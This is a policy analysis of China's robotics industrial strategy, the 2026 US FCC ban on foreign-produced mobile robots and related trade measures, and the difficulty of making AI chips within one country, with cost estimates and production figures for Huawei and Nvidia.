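Jane Heffner, the federation's president, says that China's success "is based on its national robotics strategy". The best evidence is that Chinese firms now make parts that foreigners choose to buy. Foreign robots contain Chinese harmonic drives, and China's share of world robot exports almost tripled in four years, so subsidies did more than prop up weak producers. The strategy also reduced China's exposure to supply cutoffs. For most parts, a robot maker that lost its foreign supplier could now switch to a Chinese one, perhaps with some loss of quality, whereas in 2015 it often had no alternative.

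Grant-Chapman and colleagues argue that commercial forces mattered even more than policy, and that China's rise in robotics would have been almost impossible without its huge manufacturing sector. The timing supports them, since the domestic share rose sharply when new industries started buying robots, five years after the plan. The contrast between the gears also supports them. Zhao Tongyang, founder of the humanoid maker EngineAI, can buy about 80% of his core parts within ten kilometres of his base in Shenzhen. He attributes this supply chain to "decades of accumulation" that happened to be ready when humanoids took off.

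The state also supported the electric-car makers that became good customers and suppliers for robot companies, so the effects of policy and commerce are hard to separate. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against the robot plans of 2015 to 2020 than against Chinese industrial policy as a whole. Support for the buyers of robots may have helped the industry more than support for the makers.

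China relied on foreign trade throughout. It learned from foreign factories operating in China, bought German companies, and kept importing the parts it could not make well. Its factories could afford so many robots partly because they sold goods all over the world. A country that began by shutting out foreign robots and parts would have missed most of these benefits. Export markets are also becoming less open. The five largest buyers of Chinese robots in 2015 included the United States, Germany and Japan, but by 2024 the top five were Vietnam, South Korea, Russia, India and Thailand.

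China is not fully self-sufficient in robots. 陈 and colleagues place the industry at the front of the world's second tier and expect it to join the leaders by 2035. Much of what it still lacks comes from Japan, Germany and the United States, allies that could restrict supplies together. Doing so would hurt them too, because China controls the supply of magnets. China is much safer than it was in 2015, but it still depends on other countries for the parts that take longest to replace.

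China's result offers little reason to think a medium-sized country could repeat it alone. Chinese brands sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, almost eight times as many as Germany installed from all suppliers. The United States, Japan and Germany together installed fewer than 100,000. Even a gear or motor maker with guaranteed access to all three countries would have a market about half the size of the one Chinese brands already serve at home, and a maker confined to a single country would have a far smaller one.

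## US limits on foreign-made robots, including those from allies

On 28 July 2026 the United States closed its market for mobile robots to new models from every foreign country, unless the maker obtains an exemption from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It has not tried to pool that market with those of Japan and Germany. The measure's wording applies equally to robots from American allies, although news reports such as The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* describe it as a bar on Chinese robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that China is the obvious target.

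### How the ban works

On 27 July a group of agencies convened by the White House told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, that foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" pose an unacceptable risk to national security. A 2019 law requires the FCC to act on such a finding (FCC, 2026), and the next day it added the robots to its Covered List of equipment that it may not authorise. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, advertise or sell them in the United States, so the listing works as an import ban.

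The FCC's list originally named companies, starting with Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms in 2021. Since December 2025 the FCC has also listed whole classes of goods based on where they are made. It listed drones first, then home routers, then robots and power inverters on the same day. The ban also covers robots that American companies build abroad.

The rule covers machines that move along the ground, work at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls their navigation, data collection or remote commands, according to Mondaq. Humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse vehicles, delivery robots, and many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers fit this description.

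This rule excludes drones and connected cars, which have their own rules, as well as medical robots and robots fixed in place. Japanese and European makers of the fixed arms that weld car bodies can therefore keep selling new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can keep selling models the agency has already authorised, owners can keep using their robots, and federal agencies can still buy foreign ones. The rule also excludes actuators and batteries sold on their own.

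### The security argument

K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) lists past security incidents on which the finding partly rests. A flaw revealed in early 2026 gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, including their cameras, microphones and maps of the owners' homes. In September 2025, an exploit for Unitree robots let an attacker take over one machine and use it to scan for others nearby, so an infection could in principle spread from robot to robot. In April 2025, a report described a possible factory-installed backdoor in foreign four-legged robots that gave remote users camera access and full control.

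These cases justify treating a networked robot as more than a consumer good. It carries cameras into homes and factories, and its maker can change its behaviour through updates long after the sale. Unlike a hacked router, it can also move. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the parts maker Novanta, thinks Washington barred a whole class of products because Beijing has authority over every company operating in China (Demaitre, 2026, *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*).

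Lists of named companies also have gaps. Huawei's 2023 filing of its affiliates left out HiSilicon, its chip subsidiary, and Huawei has never updated the filing, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

Little's reasoning supports a ban on robots made in China. It is much weaker for a Swedish lawn mower, because Beijing has no such authority over a company manufacturing in Sweden. The rule also fits the hacking problem poorly, since it depends on where a robot is built and what its parts cost. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), foreign design does not disqualify a robot. A robot built in Ohio from American parts could run Chinese control software and avoid the ban, while a Japanese robot would be banned however secure it was. The rule is better suited to the finding's other concern, that a cut-off of foreign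 robots could disrupt the American economy.

Robots that the FCC authorised before 28 July stay on sale even if they have flaws like these. Withdrawing them would have stranded their owners. FCC rules forbid changes to listed equipment, including security fixes, but on the day of the ban the agency waived that restriction for protective software updates until at least 1 January 2029 so that these robots could still be patched.

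### Which robots count as foreign

"Foreign-produced" here means any robot that fails the "domestic end product" test in the Buy American rules for federal purchasing. To pass, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of its total component cost. Under the regulation, the threshold rises to 75% in 2029, although K&L Gates, citing FCC guidance, gives 70%. A robot that passes needs only the ordinary FCC authorisation.

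Actuators determine the result for most humanoids. McKinsey divides the parts cost of a typical humanoid into five main groups and a remainder for items such as wiring and cooling. The table also includes supply information from McKinsey and Humanoid.guide.

| Group of parts | Share of parts cost | Main sources of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Japan for precision gears; China for magnets and 55% of the assembly of complete joints |
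| Sensors and cameras | 10–20% | Many makers of cameras; few of six-axis force sensors |
| Computers and controllers | 10–15% | Mostly Nvidia's Jetson modules, with industrial controllers |
| Frame | 5–10% | Suppliers to other industries |
| Batteries | 5–10% | Chinese, South Korean and Japanese cell makers |

Suppose a company assembles a humanoid in Ohio from parts that cost $60,000. The motors, gears and screws for its joints all come from Japan and cost $33,000, or 55% of the total. Even if every other part is American, the domestic share is only 45%, so the robot counts as foreign and the company cannot sell it. To pass, the company would have to buy more than $12,000 of the joint parts from American suppliers at the same prices, or more than $18,000 starting in 2029. Most robots would be further from the threshold. For example, if the sensors and battery were also foreign and made up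 20% of the total cost, the company could import only about a quarter of its joint parts by value.

Suppose another Ohio company buys 70% of its parts by value in the United States and the other 30%, including all its magnets, in China. Its robot passes until the end of 2028 and can go on sale, even though production would stop if Beijing withheld magnets, while the robot with no Chinese parts fails.

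The robot rule gives no credit for allied parts, although the government already had a test that does. The Defense Department's version of the Buy American rules counts parts from "qualifying countries", which are treaty partners, alongside American ones. Sidley warns manufacturers not to confuse this version with the robot rule.

### What a robot costs under the rule

Morgan Stanley's estimate that Tesla's Optimus costs $46,000 with Chinese parts and $131,000 without them is mostly cited second-hand. *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026), an investment newsletter, gives nearly the same two figures as the cost of a humanoid in general. Neither figure is in Morgan Stanley's public summary, *Humanoids* (2025), which puts the cost of one humanoid at about $200,000 in high-income countries in 2024 and lists screws, gears, motors and batteries among the parts with few American alternatives.

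Other estimates are similar at the low end but vary widely above it. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) projected about $35,000 in parts by the end of 2025 for a robot made mostly of Chinese components, with 30 actuators and fairly simple hands. McKinsey gives an industry range of $30,000 to $150,000. Designs differ so much that the cost gap between two robots is a poor measure of the cost of avoiding Chinese components. Morgan Stanley's two estimates are more useful because they compare versions of the same robot.

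The two Morgan Stanley totals do not measure the cost of the July rule, because the rule allows Chinese parts up to a limit. A rough estimate can assume that an American part costs 2.85 times as much as its Chinese equivalent, the same ratio as between the two totals, and that the company replaces just enough parts to comply.

| Version of the robot | Chinese parts kept | Replacement parts | Total parts cost |
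|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | $46,000 | none | $46,000 |
| Over 65% American | $27,800 | $51,800 | $79,600 |
| Over 75% American, from 2029 | $22,300 | $67,500 | $89,800 |
| No Chinese parts | none | $131,000 | $131,000 |

On these assumptions the rule adds about $34,000 to the cost of the robot, well under half the cost of removing China from the supply chain entirely. The company replaces only about 40% of its parts, measured at Chinese prices, because the test is based on cost, so an expensive American part raises the domestic share more than a cheap one. The added cost could well be higher, because American suppliers may charge more than Japanese or German ones, and some joint parts may have no American supplier.

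The 35% allowance also puts allied suppliers at a disadvantage, because it treats all foreign parts alike and so favors the cheapest. A Chinese gear costs less than a Japanese one and also uses up less of the allowance, so an American robot maker that now buys Japanese gears could have a reason to switch to Chinese ones. A rule in force since 13 October 2026 excludes some Chinese components by barring devices that contain certain chips from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei, but gears, magnets and batteries contain no such chips.

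Robot makers were already buying this way. Teddy Haggerty, who distributes Unitree's robots in North America and has started a company to build humanoids on Long Island, plans to make some parts himself and import others. He told The New York Times, in a report that The Indian Express also carried, that rivals who had worked hard to avoid Chinese suppliers ended up with a more expensive product. He says importing batteries and the aluminium skeleton is far cheaper. Both are small items in McKinsey's breakdown, so he could keep importing them and still pass if he found American joints.

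### Conditional approval

A foreign maker that cannot pass the test can ask the Department of War for a conditional approval. The department weighs the security risk, the resilience of the maker's supply chain and its commitment to manufacturing in the United States. Applicants must name every owner with at least 5% of the shares, give their directors' nationalities, and list all components with their countries of origin. They must also identify any part that only one supplier can provide. China collects similar information about foreign buyers through its magnet licensing.

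Applicants must also submit a dated plan to start or expand production in the United States, with planned spending, hiring and factory space. Companies report on their progress every quarter. The department can end the approval of a company that falls short and bar it from reapplying, with no appeal. Applications close on 1 January 2028. Drone makers could also qualify through a list of models that the Pentagon had already cleared, but ground robots have no equivalent.

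Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* reports that the first approvals went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, on 9 September 2026, and to ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, on 18 September. Five more followed by late October, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). South Korea's T-Robotics obtained one for all its automated guided vehicles, which carry loads around factories. The other four recipients, Matic Robots, Volley Automation, Vulcan Robotics and Haystack Robotics, are American, so US companies can evidently fail the domestic test too.

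These approvals have no expiry date and last as long as the company keeps to its production plan and passes further security checks. The FCC exempted another batch of products on 30 October, including automated material-handling systems. National Law Review calls the process an "industrial-policy bargain", in which a company gains access in return for credible steps towards American production.

There is a reasonable case for vetting companies one by one. If the United States exempted every robot built in an allied country, a Chinese company could assemble its machines there and ship them to the US. Reviewing each applicant's owners and suppliers can catch this, and the United States has so far let in firms from Sweden, India and South Korea within weeks.

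But conditional approval requires a factory in the United States. Under a trusted-partner arrangement, T-Robotics could keep building everything in South Korea, and the United States would rely on it to deliver. Conditional approval is closer to onshoring with foreign help. It may suit a company with large American sales, but a small company has to weigh the cost of a new plant against sales in a market it has barely entered. K&L Gates adds that earlier Covered List expansions led to application backlogs, so a late applicant could lose months of sales.

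The limits can also cause problems for robots already in use, because the July waiver covers only software. Intel needed to change the hardware of the automated guided vehicles in its chip factories, and on 22 October the FCC gave it a one-year waiver, the first of its kind for robots. The FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential, so other factory owners can learn little from the waiver. The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company can import for research and development from 4,000 to 40.

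### Whether the ban will produce American robot makers

Supporters of the ban value it for protecting American companies from foreign competition as well as for security. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* that the United States has acted before foreign robots become as embedded as foreign telecoms equipment once did. It expects American companies to finally be able to compete. The chief executive of Standard Bots, an American robot maker that had lobbied for such a measure, makes a similar argument by pointing to the solar industry, which he thinks subsidised foreign producers took over.

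American humanoid makers need customers. The leading ones built a few hundred robots in 2025, while the Chinese companies Unitree and Agibot together built about 10,000. Unitree's flagship humanoid sells for less than $14,000, a price no American company can come close to matching.

Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant whom Demaitre quotes, cites drones as a warning. After years of restrictions on the Chinese company DJI, the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones, and Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States did fall by 60% to 70% after the FCC listed DJI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. The full drone ban is less than a year old, so it is too early to say that it has failed.

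Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis expects little immediate harm to Chinese humanoid makers, most of which had not entered the American market. He thinks the ban is more likely to hold back American companies, because some planned to build their robots in China or other countries and cheap Chinese machines were helping win over American customers.

The comparison with China's programme is also discouraging, because Chinese parts makers had a huge home market. The American rule guarantees a market to companies that assemble robots, but it does not directly help the makers of gears and screws, whose scarcity is the main reason a humanoid has trouble passing the test. An American gear maker will have customers only if robot makers decide that buying from it costs less than moving production abroad and giving up American sales.

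### Proclamation 11077 and the threat of tariffs

On 28 October 2026 Donald Trump signed Proclamation 11077, which covers robots of all kinds, industrial machinery, and parts for both, including much of what the July rule leaves out. Its legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. After investigating for more than a year, the Commerce Department found that the United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery, makes less of this equipment than it uses, and leaves some of its capacity idle, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026). It also found that equipment from certain foreign entities poses a security risk because it handles sensitive data.

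The proclamation orders the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative to negotiate with trading partners, but imposes no tariffs. They must report to the president within 180 days, or by about 26 April 2027 according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Trump may then impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. Tariffs do not follow automatically if the talks fail, and the proclamation neither names negotiating partners nor exempts any country, according to The Hans India's *Trump orders talks on machinery imports*. The robotics investigation was the third such investigation in three months to end in talks, after those on aircraft and wind turbines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports*.

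An agreement in the talks could give allies the recognition that the July rule denies them, for example through a lower tariff on Japanese gears than on Chinese ones. Without an agreement, an American robot maker could pay duty on the same imported parts that already count against it in the domestic test. Japanese and European companies also have more at stake than they did in July, because the investigation covered fixed industrial arms and machine tools, which are among their most important exports. ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA had expanded in the United States before either measure, which should reduce the effect of a tariff on finished robots.

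South Korean parts makers are waiting to see how the talks go, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo. Their customers would normally pay any tariff, but one industry source expects those customers to demand lower prices in return and worries that higher robot prices would reduce sales. Hyundai Mobis has decided to build a US plant to make parts for Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid from 2028. The two companies belong to the same group, so the plant has a buyer. A Korean gear maker without such a customer would be building a US factory in response to a tariff that may never be imposed.

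## What it would take to make AI chips in one country

Nvidia owns no chip factory and relies on suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe. To make AI chips without foreign help, a government would have to reproduce the work of all these suppliers, and some stages of production take far longer to copy than others.

### From design software to finished chip

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Logic dies, which do the arithmetic, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine copper wiring connects them.

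| Stage | Who leads | Evidence on the time a substitute takes |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA, all based in the United States | No firm date, because the tools must fit each new manufacturing process |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type | After 2030 for China |
| Wafers and chemicals | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan) in wafers; several Japanese firms in photoresist | About three years for a Taiwanese firm's wafer plant in Texas |
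| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) | About four and a half years from TSMC's announcement of its first advanced Arizona factory to high-volume production |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | China began production about four years after South Korea |
| Packaging | TSMC | 28 months for SK Hynix merely to get from announcing a plant in Indiana to breaking ground |

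The Arizona, Texas and Indiana projects show how long an experienced company needs to start production in a new country, and a newcomer also has to learn the manufacturing process.

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with design software, which relies on detailed data about the factory's process. A new software firm therefore needs the help of a leading chipmaker as well as good programmers. In May 2025 the United States began requiring licences for sales of this software to China. It dropped the requirement about five weeks later, in a deal under which China agreed to ease its restrictions on magnet exports.

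Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto the wafer with light. China cannot buy the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, exposes the same layer several times with older machines. This slows production and adds errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, but it buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes their light sources in California, so the Netherlands is not self-sufficient in lithography either.

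A less mature process also wastes more silicon. A simple model gives the share of dies that work as

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a factory has 0.3 defects per square centimetre. About 14% of its 665-square-millimetre dies would work, against 30% of its 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei made roughly that reduction in size between its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and this year's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks that yield was the likely reason.

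High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is at least as hard to make. Manufacturers stack thin memory dies and wire them together vertically. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

Packaging, once a low-cost step in chipmaking, now limits performance because a single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers have to combine several. When TSMC made its first Arizona wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

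A finished chip needs all of these stages, so the scarcest stage limits a country's output. Rhodium Group estimates that China's SMIC could make enough logic dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 even with poor yields, and for more than 6 million with good yields and a larger share of its capacity. But it estimates that Chinese HBM was enough for only about 240,000 chips in 2026.

### What full self-sufficiency would cost

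*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, published in 2021 by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's lobby, gives the best-known estimate. Building enough local capacity at every stage to meet each region's 2019 chip consumption would have required at least $1 trillion in up-front investment and raised chip prices by 35% to 65%.

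The association was then asking Congress for factory subsidies, and a very high price for full self-sufficiency made those subsidies look modest. But the figure may well be too low today, because it predates the boom in AI chips and covers the cost of factories but not the cost of the years a country would spend with worse chips while its firms learned.

More recent figures show some of that cost, but only for parts of the chain. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. $1 billion buys 25,000 B300s. Matching their peak computing speed would take about 169,000 of Huawei's chips and cost $3.4 billion, not counting the extra buildings and electricity. It would also use 70% of the 950DTs that China's memory makers could supply with memory in 2026.

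This 3.4-fold premium depends on the job. For work limited by memory speed, the two chips cost about the same per unit of performance. But Nvidia's price includes a very large profit margin, so the gap in manufacturing cost is probably wider than the gap in price. Nvidia's software also gets more out of its hardware. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, could not complete a training run on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

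### Huawei's progress

Huawei is the closest thing to a test of whether one country can make AI chips on its own. By Epoch AI's median estimate, it will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, and each of its chips is several times more powerful than an Ascend. Huawei's 2026 output will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, while Nvidia's will have that of 23 million. Huawei will therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

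Most of those 1.5 million chips are not evidence of a Chinese HBM industry:

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, cheaper memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from old stockpiles or 2025 smuggling | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei relied on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China expands its HBM production eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

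Other forecasts sound much better for China. The bank UBS estimates that domestic firms could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and thought this would be more than enough to meet large domestic demand for logic dies. Neither forecast contradicts Epoch AI's. SemiAnalysis was counting logic dies, which are no longer the scarcest part. UBS was estimating domestic firms' share of the Chinese market, a measure of self-sufficiency that rises when imports fall, even if Chinese buyers get fewer chips than they want.

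Chips sold under Chinese brands can also contain foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The most concrete evidence on Chinese AI infrastructure, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of an older model. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, then inferred which chips filled the racks from Huawei's sales over time. Because 910Cs can contain foreign parts, the estimate doesn't show how many chips China can make on its own.

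Together these chips amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The 7% compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, and at least two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. Still, one of China's biggest AI data centres is small by American standards, and it runs mostly on a chip model that relied on Taiwanese and South Korean parts.

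Despite the chip shortage, Chinese AI labs have kept up partly by renting computers abroad and using smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that renting provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggling another fifth. The Commerce Department has just made such renting much harder, and on 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which should hinder smuggling. Huawei's output will therefore soon matter more, though legal imports could still far exceed it. The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

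### American subsidies and the 10% finding

According to the Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026), the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion over five years, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, alongside a 25% tax credit for new factories. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% for factories begun by the end of 2026. A month later the government converted grants it had promised Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

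The Commerce Department concluded in December 2025 that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. A die that TSMC etches in Arizona and packages in Taiwan would presumably not count as fully manufactured in the United States. The department had not published its report when Donald Trump acted on it in January, so it was unclear how the figure was calculated. Counting chips would give a very different percentage from counting dollars, because older, cheaper types make up nearly 90% of the chips sold worldwide. The 10% figure is fair evidence of heavy dependence, but it is a poor measure of how many AI chips the country could make in an emergency.

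### The chip tariffs of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the United States imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, under the same national security law as the later robotics proclamation. Its scope is very narrow. The White House named two chips it covers, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and chips for research, start-ups, repairs, consumer electronics, factory machinery or the public sector.

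Ransdell (2026), in *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, suggests a reason for this odd design. Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25%. The new export rules require testing in the United States before shipment, so chips going from Taiwan to China would pass through American customs. If the aim was to collect that 25%, the tariff is a charge on exports to China and does little to bring factories to the United States. It may not raise much money, because China has since in effect blocked imports of the H200.

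The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether the data-centre exemption should survive, but had published nothing by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large cloud companies, estimates that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association is defending its members' interests, but some economic harm is plausible because a tariff on imported AI chips raises the cost of American data centres years before American factories could replace the imports.

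A broader tariff may follow. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect duties, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reported from Taiwan that Washington had still not announced the rates by late November. Separate tariffs the administration proposed that month exempt chips and most chipmaking equipment, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

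Under terms Taiwan has already negotiated for the broader tariff, its chips will enter duty-free up to a quota, with a tariff of at most 15% beyond that. Companies that build in the United States can import 2.5 times their capacity there without duty, Taiwan's economy minister said in December, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*. A firm with an American factory for 10,000 wafers a month could therefore import the output of another 25,000 duty-free, making only 29% of its American supply domestically. The terms would raise domestic production from a low base while leaving most of the supply with a partner, which is closer to allied cooperation than Lutnick's description suggests.

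Companies are building plants in the United States. SK Hynix broke ground in August on its memory-packaging plant in Indiana, a project of more than $4 billion, and Samsung is adding an advanced factory in Texas to its older one there, the South Korean news site iNews24 reported. UMC of Taiwan and Intel expect to start joint production of 12-nanometre chips next year. The Texas wafer plant, owned by Taiwan's GlobalWafers, has won a ten-year contract with Micron, the largest in the company's history. Most of these projects predate the January tariff, so subsidies and demand for AI chips explain them better than the tariff does.

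### Europe, Japan and South Korea

The European Union's first Chips Act, in 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors warned in April 2025 that the share would probably reach only 11.7%, and that July Intel cancelled its German factory, the programme's planned showpiece. In September 2025 all 27 member states backed a call for a successor, Chips Act 2.0, with "indispensability" among its goals alongside prosperity and resilience. An indispensable Europe would control steps in chip production that other countries cannot do without, as it already does through ASML, even if it made few of its own chips. This goal is more attainable than a 20% share of world production, but it protects Europe only if the threat of losing access to European machines deters other countries from cutting off its chip supply.

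Japan is trying to return to the most advanced chip manufacturing. The government plans to put a total of about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $19 billion) into Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. Rapidus uses a process developed with IBM and lithography machines from ASML. Even if it succeeds, Japan will have brought one stage of chip production home with American and Dutch help. Rapidus still has to find customers willing to leave TSMC.

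South Korea is strong in memory chips. In April 2025 it raised its support package for the chip industry to 33 trillion won, about $23 billion, much of it in cheap loans. It has been weaker in materials. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korean firms replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride fairly quickly, but still relied on Japanese suppliers for the finest photoresists.

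### What partial onshoring buys

No government described here is likely to make competitive AI chips alone this decade. A partial programme can still be worth funding, because the first part of domestic production is the most valuable. If foreign supply were cut off, a government could direct even 10% of normal supply to the armed forces, power grids and hospitals. A running factory also has trained staff and working machines, so its owner can expand it sooner than a newcomer could build one.

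The protection that domestic chipmaking gives against a supply cutoff depends on the production stage with the least domestic capacity. Suppose American factories could fabricate 30% of the AI chips the country needs but package only 10%. If Taiwan stopped shipping, the country would have only 10% of the chips it needs, and spending on packaging would help more than another fabrication plant, which would add nothing. SK Hynix's Indiana plant will help with packaging, although the memory dies will presumably still come from South Korea.

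Gradual measures also suit AI chips better than magnets, because a data centre keeps running for years after its chip supplier stops selling to it, while a motor factory uses up magnets every day. If chip supplies were cut off, a country's computing power would stop growing long before it shrank. Chip factories are more exposed, since photoresist spoils within months and lithography machines need regular servicing. SMIC still relies on foreign firms for that servicing, and a bill before the US Congress would press allies to end it.

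Some gaps are cheap to close. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which goes into high-frequency chips and military optics. Other countries could recover gallium as a by-product at existing alumina refineries, such as the one in Gramercy, Louisiana. In their chapter for the Oxford Semiconductor Conference, Sethi, Allen and Lange recommend "precision, not scale", meaning grants and guaranteed purchases for particular refineries. This gallium would cost more than China's, but the market is so small that a government could cover the difference for far less than the price of a chip factory.

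An American or Japanese copy of ASML's advanced lithography machine would take many years and a great deal of money, and it would only replace a supplier in a friendly country. The same engineers could do more good in packaging or memory. China has no such supplier, so it makes sense for Beijing to fund a worse machine that arrives in the 2030s. Huawei's chips already give China some protection. If every foreign source closed, Chinese companies would still have a growing supply of computing power, though by Epoch AI's figures it would be about a hundredth of Nvidia's output in 2028.

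## Whether self-reliance fragments supply chains, and at what cost

Huawei's Ascend chips make it harder to cut China off from AI chips, but they also duplicate the work of Nvidia's suppliers at a higher cost. Critics of self-reliance call this fragmentation, and also use the word for two other changes, which have quite different costs.

Trade can move to other partners, as when an American company buys a motor in Vietnam that it used to buy in China. This rerouting costs the difference in price plus any extra freight. Duplication usually costs more, because a country builds a factory for goods that a foreign factory could have supplied, and each factory then serves a smaller market. Incompatible rules or standards keep a product made for one market out of another, so a company that sells in both has to design, test and stock two versions.

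The American rule on foreign robots could force makers to build two versions of a robot, one with enough American parts to sell in the United States and a cheaper one for everyone else. Suppose the second version costs $20 million to design and test. That adds $200 to the cost of each unit if the maker sells 100,000 of them, but $10,000 if it sells 2,000. Software can divide markets even without a law, since programs written for Nvidia's chips need reworking before they run well on Huawei's.

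### Where trade has moved since 2018

The United States put tariffs on many Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019 and raised them steeply in 2025. China's share of American imports fell from 22% in 2017 to 13% in 2024 and 9% in 2025, according to DHL figures in East & Partners' *Chinese Share of US Imports Halves to 9%* (2026). The value of American imports from China fell nearly 30% in 2025, to $308 billion, after falling only 9% between 2015 and 2024 (Lazzaro 2026, for S&P Global). McKinsey Global Institute's *Global trade regional updates* put the further fall in China's share in 2026 at 2.7 percentage points, with other Asian suppliers gaining.

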